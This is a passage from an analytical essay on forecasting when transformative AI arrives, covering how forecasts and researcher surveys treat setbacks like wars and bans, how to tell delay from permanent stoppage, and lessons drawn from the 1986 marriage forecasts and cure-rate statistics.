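It would be a mistake to read the 62% as the chance that these events prevent AI. Moving the deadline to 2100 gives the world another 57 years of possible wars and depressions, so if such events stopped AI permanently, the chance of derailment would rise. Instead it falls by more than half, which means that most of the 62% is delay. (The comparison is rough, because each column assumes that the technology would otherwise be ready by its own deadline.)

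A short delay can have such a large effect because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that AI, if it came by 2043 at all, would more likely than not come in the last five years of the period. Sanders expects the loss of TSMC's plants to delay AI by only a handful of years, but says that this might still have an even chance of pushing it past 2043.

If AI would otherwise arrive between the start of 2038 and the end of 2042, with every moment equally likely, a three-year delay would push it past 2042 in 60% of cases. If arrival were instead spread evenly from 2043 to 2100, the same delay would push it past 2100 in only about 5% of cases. At the baseline arrival rate of 10% a year from the end of 2026, the delay would push AI past 2042 in 9% of the cases where it would otherwise have arrived by then.

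According to the essay itself, readers who expect AI within five or ten years should reduce the derailment figures substantially. This applies to Scott Alexander's forecast, for example, which has a median of 2034.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Of the remaining 59%, about 43 points are cases where the technology or industry is not ready, and the other 16 are cases where it would have been ready but something derailed it. Neither group should be counted entirely as "never". AI that misses 2100 for technical reasons, for example, could arrive in 2110.

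The 16 points come closest to a forecast of permanent stops, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reason that a delay of a few decades would no longer matter by 2100. But a war in 2095 could still delay AI until just after 2100. Their 28% also looks high for permanent stops. Estimated rates of 0.1% a year for unrelated disasters and 0.08% a year for setbacks that never end together give a 13% chance of a permanent stop between 2023 and 2100.

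The easiest way to catch this error is to look for the same forecasters' figures for later dates. Sanders guessed about 3% by 2053, so the published and informal figures rise from 0.4% to 3% to 41%. Someone who gives those figures expects AI to be late. According to the essay's conclusion, nothing in the result implies that AI's promise will go unfulfilled forever.

### What critics said about multiplying the risks

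Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's essay drew long objections on the forum where they posted it. Several critics accused it of the "multiple stage fallacy", in which listing enough steps and multiplying their probabilities can make almost any event look unlikely. Sanders asked in reply which alternative routes to AI the list had missed, and some of the answers were good.

One critic asked whether the essay meant that a war over Taiwan would make AI impossible. Sanders said no. He explained that the 70% was the chance that war would not delay AI beyond 2043, and that most wars, pandemics and depressions would not delay it that long. The critic then objected that war was a reason to expect later dates, not a separate step, and that a forecaster who counted such reasons should also count reasons to expect earlier ones.

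The critic was right about the method. Multiplying by 70% works for a question about 2043, but it discards the delayed cases. Anyone who wants a full date distribution has to add them back at later dates. Otherwise the curve levels off too low, as if every setback were permanent.

Other objections concerned the conditions attached to each probability. The war estimate assumes that the world is otherwise on track for transformative AI by 2043, which in the essay means that chip production has grown enormously. One critic argued that Taiwan would matter much less in that world than it does today, so the 30% estimate is too high. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that the estimate might have relied too heavily on today's distribution of chip plants.

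The same critic made a similar point about regulation. Strict rules would slow research and chip production, so if both had gone well, there would probably be no strict rules. Multiplying a pessimistic figure for technology by a pessimistic figure for regulation can therefore count the same setback twice. The critic later said the 70% for regulation might be reasonable anyway.

A third objection was that if the five technical steps have only a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043, they will probably succeed just before the deadline, leaving little time for a war or a pandemic to interfere. Sanders answered that the derailing events come earlier. The first part of the calculation is the probability of AI by 2043 if nothing derails it, and the second is the probability that something derails a world that was on course. That makes the arithmetic consistent, but the critic pointed out that some of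 the essay's arguments assume advanced AI already exists, such as the claim that AI will make engineered pandemics easier. A war in 2028 needs a different probability from a war that breaks out because a country has nearly built transformative AI.

Another commenter doubted the 5% figure for depression, arguing that an economy in which AI already did a fifth of today's tasks would be less likely to fall into one, and that perhaps one financial crisis in ten would derail AI, instead of one in two. The second change alone would cut the figure to 1%. Sanders replied that they were more comfortable predicting the years before AI became cheap and widespread. AI funding now depends heavily on borrowing, so one in ten looks too low for a severe depression. But the estimated delay of about two years would rarely determine whether AI arrived by 2043.

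Sanders and one commenter also disagreed about whether the risks are independent. The commenter saw the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War as a chain of causes. Sanders thought the worst wars, pandemics and depressions of the past century had been fairly independent, and said the forecast's estimate of each risk was meant to be conditional on the others not occurring. The answer makes little difference for depression, because even if wars caused every depression, removing the separate 5% risk would raise the chance of avoiding derailment only from 38% to 40%.

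The objection that changed the result most was that the essay left out lucky events that could put AI back on schedule. The critic who raised the question of timing proposed three: an international race, a breakthrough by an expensive early AI, and an investment boom. If each had a 5% chance of putting AI back on schedule, the probability of AI by 2043 would be 14%, not 0.4%. Sanders agreed that including such events was very reasonable and that the essay had given them no probability.

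The 14% is too high on the essay's own assumptions. As the critic acknowledged, a world that is not on track would often miss 2043 by decades, so an investment boom would rarely be enough to meet that date. But even at 1% each, the three events would raise the result to 3.3%, about eight times the published figure. When a forecast is this close to zero, small chances of unexpected success affect it more than the exact probability of war.

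### Forecasts with an unstated condition

A forecast that assumes no setbacks can look the same as one that covers every case. The AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that they had not thought much about the question, and limited the forecasts to development at full technical speed. They considered this more informative than weighing different degrees of slowdown.

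The change makes the new forecasts easier to use, because a forecaster knows that setbacks still have to be added. The reasons the three give for their late dates confirm this. Lifland allows for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a shortage of training data. Halstead suspects that AI's judgement and alignment will improve more slowly than its technical skill, and also allows for unknown problems. None of these is a war, a depression or a law, so a forecaster can add those events without counting anything twice.

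Comparisons with the group's earlier forecasts are less reliable. If a forecaster had previously allowed for a slowdown, any move in August to earlier dates could partly reflect the new definition instead of new evidence.

The condition also matters because Kokotajlo gives only a 20% chance of no slowdown at all. Many of the slowdowns he has in mind might begin only after the Automated Coder exists, in which case they would delay only the later milestones, which are closer to transformative AI.

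Halstead's figures give a rough estimate of the condition's effect. If setbacks begin at the estimated rate of 13% a year and each causes a delay of 2.3 years, the 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 falls to about 52%, and the 80% chance by January 2035 falls to about 74%.

Before the clarification, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticised the same group because its "all-things-considered" forecasts did not mention a conflict over Taiwan. The post also criticised a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan only in 2034, and only in response to US cyberattacks on Chinese AI development. China could attack much earlier, and for reasons unrelated to AI.

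According to the post, a model may leave out such shocks, but forecasters should say so and estimate how likely the shocks are. The August update disclosed the omission but gave no probability for a war or a slowdown, so users still have to supply one. The post says its argument matters less to people who are confident that AI will be well on the way to superintelligence before 2030. Halstead's August forecast left a 40% chance that even the Automated Coder would not have arrived by January 2030, so the argument still applies to it.

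When forecasters don't state whether they accounted for setbacks, a reader can check why they give any probability to late dates. If every reason is technical, the forecast probably leaves out setbacks, even if its title suggests otherwise. Phrases such as "all things considered" are poor evidence that setbacks are included, because forecasters may mean only that they have corrected for a model's faults.

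### Surveys that told respondents to ignore disruption

Respondents to surveys of AI researchers often have to assume no major disruption, but people who read only the headline result miss this condition. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled 170 people from four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

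The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The abstract reports a one-in-two chance around 2040–2050 and nine in ten by 2075, but omits that the question excluded wars and depressions. Someone who reads only the abstract will think the 2075 date allows for them.

An earlier survey by Sandberg and Bostrom in 2011 used a narrower condition, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress", so respondents could still allow for a recession or a national ban. The median date for a 50% chance was 2050, but comparing the two surveys can't isolate the effect of the wording, because the respondents were different.

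Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. One question asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and included the same no-disruption condition, word for word. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The abstract includes the condition ("if science continues undisrupted"), so anyone who quotes 2047 without it is leaving out part of the published forecast.

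Some of the researchers were also asked, without the condition, when machines would be able to do every occupation. The 50% date for this question was 2116, 69 years later than for the first, although the two achievements sound almost the same.

| Question | Condition | How a respondent could answer "never" | What happened to those answers | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom: most professions | no major disruption | tick a box | left out of the averages | 2040 |
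| Grace and colleagues: every task | no major disruption | type "never" instead of a number of years | set to 100 million years | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues: every occupation | none | type "never" instead of a number of years | set to 100 million years | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the 69-year gap. They mention that it could be the respondents' allowance for wars, slumps and bans, but there are other possible explanations. The occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, though they were told to consider only what was feasible.

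Disruption can explain only a small part of the gap. The estimated setbacks add 0.3 to 0.44 years to each year of progress, depending on whether the rare twenty-year halts are included. Over the 24 years from 2023 to 2047, that adds seven to eleven years. The rest of the gap probably reflects the wording of the questions, which can have very large effects. For the question about tasks, researchers who chose a date for each probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who chose a probability for each date put it 34 years away.

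A survey could measure the effect of the condition by giving it to a random half of respondents. Until one does, a forecaster who uses the 2047 date should treat it as a forecast without setbacks and add them, which moves it to between 2054 and 2058. The 2116 date may already include an unknown amount of disruption, so it is a poor starting point for this adjustment.

### What the surveys did with "never"

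In Müller and Bostrom's poll, respondents chose a year between 2012 and 5000 for each of three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), or ticked "never". Two people ticked "never" for 10%, seven for 50% and 28 for 90%. A "never" for 90% meant that the probability of AI would never reach 90%, not that AI would never exist. The 28 therefore put the chance that AI never arrives above 10%, and the seven put it above 50%.

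Müller and Bostrom left out the "never" answers, so their published dates describe only the people who thought each probability would eventually be reached. This hardly affects the 50% date, because only seven of the 170 respondents answered "never" for it. If the 28 who answered "never" for the 90% date are counted as later than any year, the median falls at about the 60th percentile of the people who named a year, so it would be later than the published 2075.

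The answers about "never" also look unreliable. In a question about research methods, 17.8% of respondents agreed that no method would ever contribute to this kind of AI. Anyone who believed that should have ticked "never" for all three probabilities, but only two people ticked it for the 10% date. A forecaster can infer from the poll that a minority seriously doubted that AI was possible, but can't derive a precise probability that it will never arrive.

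Even a precise figure would cover only part of what a forecaster needs. Because the question excludes disruption, an answer of "never" can reflect only a belief that the problem is too hard or that people will choose not to solve it. The forecaster must separately add the chance that a nuclear war or engineered pandemic ends development.

Grace and colleagues recorded "never" answers as 100 million years, and report that the exact number made no difference to their results. They then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and averaged the distributions. Every gamma distribution eventually reaches 100%, so it leaves no probability for "never".

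Suppose a researcher thinks that AI will arrive within 20 years or not at all. The researcher might give a 50% chance within 10 years, 60% within 20 and 60% within 40. A gamma curve always rises towards 100%, so fitting one to these answers turns the researcher's 40% chance of "never" into a long tail of late arrivals.

This probably matters little for the 2047 date, which falls within the period the questions covered. It matters more for the 2116 date. Half of the researchers gave probabilities only for fixed dates, the last of which was 2073, fifty years ahead. For later years, the shape of the fitted curve determines the forecast for this half of the sample.

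### Open last categories

Some surveys have an open-ended last option, such as "more than 50 years", and no separate option for "never". Müller and Bostrom reproduce a 1972 poll in which the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence. A quarter of them chose more than 50 years. Some might have meant 60 years and others never, but both groups had to choose the same option. The five percentages that Müller and Bostrom took from Michie's graph add up to only 62%, so the views of the rest are unknown.

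A later poll shows how much such a category can hide. At AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary, organisers offered participants "never" as a separate option. The table shows three questions from the first day.

| The earliest date when | Last dated category | Never | "Never" as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| machines can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% (more than 50 years) | 41% | 50% |
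| people understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate thought | 29% (within 100 years or more) | 21% | 42% |
| people understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought | 40% (more than 50 years) | 14% | 25% |

If the first question had ended with "more than 50 years", the result would have been a single category containing 82% of the votes, half of them meaning late and half meaning never. A forecaster also cannot use the ratio from one question to split other open categories, because the share of "never" ranged from a quarter to a half across three related questions at a single conference.

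These were votes, so they show how many people chose each answer, not how much probability anyone gave it. Individual forecasts can be ambiguous in the same way. Halstead's last 10% after January 2050 and Scott Alexander's 25% after 2045 are both open-ended, so they don't separate late from never. Putting all of Alexander's 25% into the never-mass would mean a one-in-four chance that AI never exists, which Alexander did not say.

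A category is open if it has a starting date but no end date, or if the published probabilities stop short of 100%. To separate late from never, an analyst can ask the forecaster for two more numbers, the chance of arrival by a distant date such as 2200 and the chance of no arrival by then. If the forecaster is unavailable, it is most honest to report the remainder as undivided and test how much the conclusion depends on the split.

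### Treating a permanent stop as a delay

The opposite error is to assume that every setback ends, as Blanco and colleagues did for every collapse of civilisation in their simulations. A spreadsheet that moves some of the probability of AI twenty years later has the same limitation unless the forecaster separately includes the chance that a setback is permanent.

People can also make this error by assuming that a measure announced as temporary will end. In 2011, a forecaster might have entered Germany's reactor shutdown as a three-month delay, but it became permanent. The official length of a pause on AI would be just as bad a guide to the chance that it never ends.

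If 5% of halts that last twenty years turn out to be permanent, treating them all as permanent overstates the probability that AI never arrives by about fifteen percentage points, while treating them all as temporary understates it by less than one. Forecasters without time for the full calculation should therefore count setbacks as delays.

That shortcut is unsafe when the setback is a worldwide ban, because no rival would be left to end it. It is also unsafe for anyone whose decision depends on the probability that AI never arrives, because it gives 1.3% instead of the full calculation's 2.1%.

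A model confuses late with never if its cumulative probability of AI arriving climbs to 100% however dangerous the inputs are. A simple test is to raise the rate of nuclear war tenfold. If AI only arrives later and the probability that it never arrives stays at zero, the model cannot represent a permanent stop.

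## Why results cannot separate late from never for decades

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both use the worked example of twenty-year halts, with its 16.7% chance that a setback comes before AI. Ana expects development to resume after the halt, so she assigns the 16.7% to AI arriving late. Ben expects it never to resume, so he assigns the 16.7% to AI never arriving.

In the worked example, Ana's and Ben's curves are identical until the end of 2046. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and its outcome into a score, so any scoring rule will give them the same scores for those dates, whatever happens.

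The longer the halts, the longer Ana's and Ben's forecasts agree. If they disagreed instead about setbacks that begin at a rate of 13% a year and last 2.3 years each, Ana would give about 54% for the end of 2036 and Ben 39%. So confusing late with never is hardest to detect when the halts are long, which is also when it matters most.

### Marking the two forecasts in 2076

For the end of 2076, Ana says 97% and Ben says 83%. A common scoring rule squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

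| By the end of 2076 | Ana (97%) | Ben (83%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI has arrived | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| AI has not arrived | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Ana wins narrowly if AI has arrived, and Ben wins by a wide margin if it has not. But a single outcome is weak evidence about who was right. Ben gave AI an 83% chance of arriving by then, so its arrival would hardly refute that forecast.

The marks can also be misleading. If AI arrives in 2033 without any setback, the question about 2076 is settled at once and Ana gets the better mark, even though she and Ben gave the same probability to an arrival in 2033 and disagree only about what follows a setback. A better test is to compare the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. These are equal for an arrival in 2033, but for an arrival at the end of 2076 Ana's is ten times Ben's.

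The same comparison works if AI stays away.

| AI has not arrived by the end of | Ana's probability | Ben's probability | Evidence for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2046 | 24% | 24% | none |
| 2056 | 14% | 19% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 2066 | 7% | 17% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 2076 | 3% | 17% | 5.8 to 1 |

Someone who now gives Ben a 5% chance of being right and Ana a 95% chance would give Ben only a 23% chance after fifty years without AI.

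### The marriage forecasts of 1986

Demographers faced the same problem with American marriages in the 1980s, and the women they studied are now old enough for us to know who was right. Neil Bennett and Patricia Craig, sociologists at Yale, and David Bloom, an economist at Harvard, used a mathematical model and data from a June 1982 census survey to project how many of the women would ever marry (Stars and Stripes, 1986).

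Newsweek put the results on its cover. It reported that white college-educated women born in the mid-1950s had a 20% chance of marrying if they were still single at 30, 5% at 35, and 2.6% at 40. Newsweek retracted the story twenty years later, according to CJR's *Newsweek Discovers Doomed Spinsters Marrying* (2006). The magazine found eleven of the single women from the original article, and eight of them had married.

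Bloom and Bennett (1985), in *Marriage Patterns in the United States*, had already applied this kind of model to the same survey. The model describes each generation of women with three numbers: the average age at first marriage, the spread of ages around it, and the share who ever marry. Its curve of first marriages by age has a fixed shape, taken from Swedish marriages of 1865–69. The model stretches and shifts this curve to fit the marriages so far, then uses it to predict the rest.

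If few women in a generation have married by 27, they may be marrying later but in the usual numbers, or fewer of them may be marrying at all. The records up to 27 look much the same either way, so the choice between these explanations depends on the assumed curve. Bloom and Bennett fitted a curve and found that marriage was becoming rarer, with "only a slight tendency for women to delay marriage". They expected 13% of women then in their late twenties never to marry, against 4% of those in their late forties.

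A woman born in 1955 was 26 or 27 at the time of the survey. Nobody had yet observed her generation at 35 or 40, so the odds for those ages came from the curve.

In *Marriage Delayed or Marriage Forgone?*, Goldstein and Kenney (2001) repeated the exercise with a 1995 survey. They forecast that close to 90% of women born in the 1950s and early 1960s would marry, about the same share as among women born at the start of the 20th century. For college graduates born in 1960–64, the forecast was 94.6%, higher than for women without a degree.

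Goldstein and Kenney also fitted a model in which marriage spreads through a generation by social pressure. It gave almost the same answers as the Swedish curve on the same data, so the errors were not unique to the Swedish curve. The forecasts changed more between surveys than between models. The next table shows what the Swedish curve predicted for roughly the same women as they grew older.

| Survey | Age of women born in the early 1950s | Forecast share who never marry |
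|---|---|---|
| June 1982 | late twenties | 13% |
| June 1985 | about 30 to 34 | 11% |
| June 1995 | about 40 to 44 | 9% |

Some of the fall reflects differences between samples, since a separate survey in 1987–88 had already given 9%. But the figure would also have fallen if many of the women had been late.

These seemingly small differences caused such a scare because Newsweek's odds applied only to women who were still single. Suppose 30% of a group of women are unmarried at 30. If a fifth of them later marry, 24% of the whole group stays single for life. If two-thirds marry, 10% stays single. An error of 14 points in the share who never marry is then an error of more than 45 points in the odds of marrying for women still single at 30.

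Jean Moorman, a researcher at the Census Bureau, projected that a college-educated woman had a 66% chance of marrying if she was single at 30 and a 23% chance if she was single at 40, according to TIME's *Marriage It's Never Too Late*. Moorman conceded that these figures might be a bit high. By 1996, the Census Bureau's estimate for a single woman of 40 had risen to 40.8%, according to Reason's *Prince Charming vs. OBL*.

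### What the women did

Moorman's figure for 40-year-olds was close to what happened. *Marriage and Women Over 40* (Parker-Pope, 2010) reported that 20% of white women college graduates who were 40 and had never married in 1990 married within the next ten years. That is nearly eight times the 2.6% in Newsweek, although these women were born a few years earlier than those in the forecast.

Isen and Stevenson (2010), in *Women's Education and Family Behavior*, show that early marriage rates were a misleading guide to how many women would ever marry. The share of 25-year-old college graduates who had married fell from 74% in 1970 to 53% in 1980. Yet among graduates aged 50, the share who had ever married fell by only 2 points between 1980 and 2007, when women born in the mid-1950s were reaching that age. Nearly all of the decline at 25 came from women marrying later.

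Goldstein and Kenney's forecast was also wrong in places. Isen and Stevenson point out that when the women it covered turned 40, White graduates had still not overtaken other White women in the share who had married. *Projected lifetime prevalence of marriage for U.S. Black and White women* (Cohen 2022) compares the forecast with data up to 2020 for women born in 1960–64. The forecast of 93% for White women was close, but the forecast of 64% for Black women was more than ten points too low. About a tenth of the Black women in that generation married after 35, which could not be predicted from records that stopped in their early thirties. Cohen concludes that when people are delaying marriage, a projection made during the change, from low early rates, will underestimate how many eventually marry.

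But some of the decline was permanent. The Institute for Family Studies' *Are Americans Just Delaying Marriage or Forgoing It Altogether?* cites the demographer Steven Ruggles, who found that younger generations had kept diverging from the historical pattern that Goldstein and Kenney relied on. Cohen calculates that at 2019 rates 86% of White women and 62% of Black women would ever marry. A forecaster who had concluded from 1986 that every decline is only a delay would have been wrong about these younger women.

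Bloom and Bennett had tested their model by hiding the last ten years of data for women aged 36 to 50 in 1982. They fitted the curve to the remaining data and got nearly the same estimates as with the full record. But these women had reached marrying age before marriage rates began to fall around 1970, so the test included no generation that had delayed marriage. A forecaster who tests a model of AI's arrival only on technologies that were never interrupted will learn just as little about how well it handles setbacks.

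### How long statisticians have to watch

Medical statisticians meet this problem when they estimate what share of patients a treatment has cured. Some patients will relapse and others never will, but on any given day the cured patients look the same as those who have not relapsed yet. If *c* is the share who will never relapse, and *W* is the fraction of the others who are still waiting to, then

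share without a relapse so far = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *W*.

The study measures only the left-hand side, and many pairs of *c* and *W* give the same total. Ana and Ben, for example, both give a 24% chance that AI will not have arrived by the end of 2046. For Ana, *c* is zero and *W* is 24%. For Ben, *c* is 16.7% and *W* is 9%, and 0.167 + 0.833 × 0.09 is also 24%.

The ambiguity disappears once *W* is close to zero, because nearly everyone who was going to relapse has done so. Statisticians therefore want to follow patients past the latest plausible time of relapse. They look for a curve that falls and then levels off, with no more relapses over a long stretch. Many patients must still be under observation during that stretch, because a flat line based on three people is weak evidence.

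Marriage records can meet both conditions. Few women marry for the first time after 40, and Goldstein and Kenney had data on about 5,000 women in each five-year generation. They also tested how shorter observation affects accuracy by leaving out the later years of generations whose marriages were complete. Using records up to age 30, they predicted the share who eventually married to within 2 percentage points, and using records up to 25, to within about 3.5. The predictions tended to be too low, so they forecast only for women who had reached 30.

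AI fails both conditions. If there were a thousand copies of the world, all starting at the end of 2026, Ana and Ben would both expect about 242 of them to be without AI at the end of 2046, so a count then could not settle the argument. At the end of 2076 Ana would expect 29 and Ben 169, and a count would settle it. Forecasters have only one world, and until AI arrives they can observe only that it has not arrived yet.

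We also don't know how long we would have to wait without transformative AI before concluding that it will never arrive. Doctors can say that a certain cancer rarely returns after ten years because they have data from thousands of earlier patients. No world has ever built transformative AI, so we have no similar data on when it arrives. Other technologies are a poor substitute, since three of the seven interruptions caused by fear or law are still going on. Long pauses can also end, as when the United States resumed approving reactors after 33 years.

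Even a very long wait would not prove Ben right, because as long as anyone is left to mark the forecast, someone might still build AI. With a cut-off date, the forecast could be settled, but if that date is 2200, nobody now alive is likely to see the answer.

### Asking for the never-mass separately

The judge cannot wait decades for results, but can ask Ana and Ben questions today that expose their disagreement. The simplest is to ask each for the probability of "never", and the cut-off date that defines it, before asking for any other dates. A forecaster who starts with the dates may assign the leftover probability to "never" without thinking about it.

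The probability that the Automated Coder never arrives has to fit the rest of the distribution. Brendan Halstead put 90% of his probability before January 2050, so putting more than 10% on never would contradict his forecast. A figure close to 10% would also be questionable, because it would leave almost no probability for an arrival after 2050.

A second, more revealing question is how likely it is that AI will never arrive if it has not arrived by the end of 2046. Ana's forecast implies zero and Ben's implies 69%. The fuller calculation, in which 5% of twenty-year halts are permanent and other disasters can also end development, implies about 9%, although its never-mass is only 2.1%. As with the women still single at 30, the chance is much larger among the cases in which AI has not yet arrived than among all cases. Anyone who finds their own implied answer absurd should change their never-mass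 now.

### Asking for a distribution after each setback

The judge should then ask when AI would arrive if there were a war, a funding collapse or a backlash, taking each separately. Ben would have to say that a halt beginning in 2030 means AI never comes, and explain why nobody would restart development. Many people who have made Ben's mistake in a spreadsheet would notice it at this point.

If a setback comes first, Ana puts the chance of AI by the end of 2076 at 84%, and Ben puts it at zero. Their overall forecasts differ by only 14 points, because both see a five-in-six chance of no setback.

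The weighted average of the separate answers should equal the overall forecast. Ana gives 99.8% by 2076 if no setback comes first and 84% if one does. Weighted by 83.3% and 16.7%, these average 97%. If Ana had announced 90% overall instead, either one of the parts would be wrong or the overall figure would already include some disruption.

### Scoring setbacks and the first years of recovery

A judge can check every year whether a setback has begun. Suppose one forecaster puts the combined rate of AI and setbacks at 13% a year and another puts it at 2%. The chance of ten years with neither would be 27% under the first rate and 82% under the second, so that outcome would favor the lower rate by three to one. This evidence is modest, but it would be available by 2036. Forecasts for each kind of setback would give the judge more results, and forecasts for several countries would give more still.

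The first years of a setback provide evidence of whether it is temporary. The two published estimates for replacing TSMC's output, 20 months and about 15 years, would be easy to tell apart by the third year of a war. A judge could ask forecasters in advance for the probability that world production of advanced chips will regain half its old level within three years. If one says 80% and another 10%, and production recovers that much, their squared-error scores are 0.04 and 0.81. After a funding collapse, the judge could ask whether spending on AI data centres will begin to rise again within four years. After a ban, the judge could ask whether governments will loosen it or renew it when it first expires.

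These marks test the forecaster's view of recovery and are only indirect evidence about AI. A revival in spending would not prove that AI was back on course, because a technology can return on a much smaller scale, as American reactor construction did.

A slow start is even weaker evidence that AI will never arrive. In the third year of a funding collapse, someone will fit a curve to the decline and conclude that it never will. Bloom and Bennett did much the same with the marriages of women in their twenties. It would be safer to compare the decline with earlier interruptions at the same stage, including those that eventually ended. In 1990, three years into the second AI winter, spending on AI was also falling, but heavy investment came more than twenty years later.
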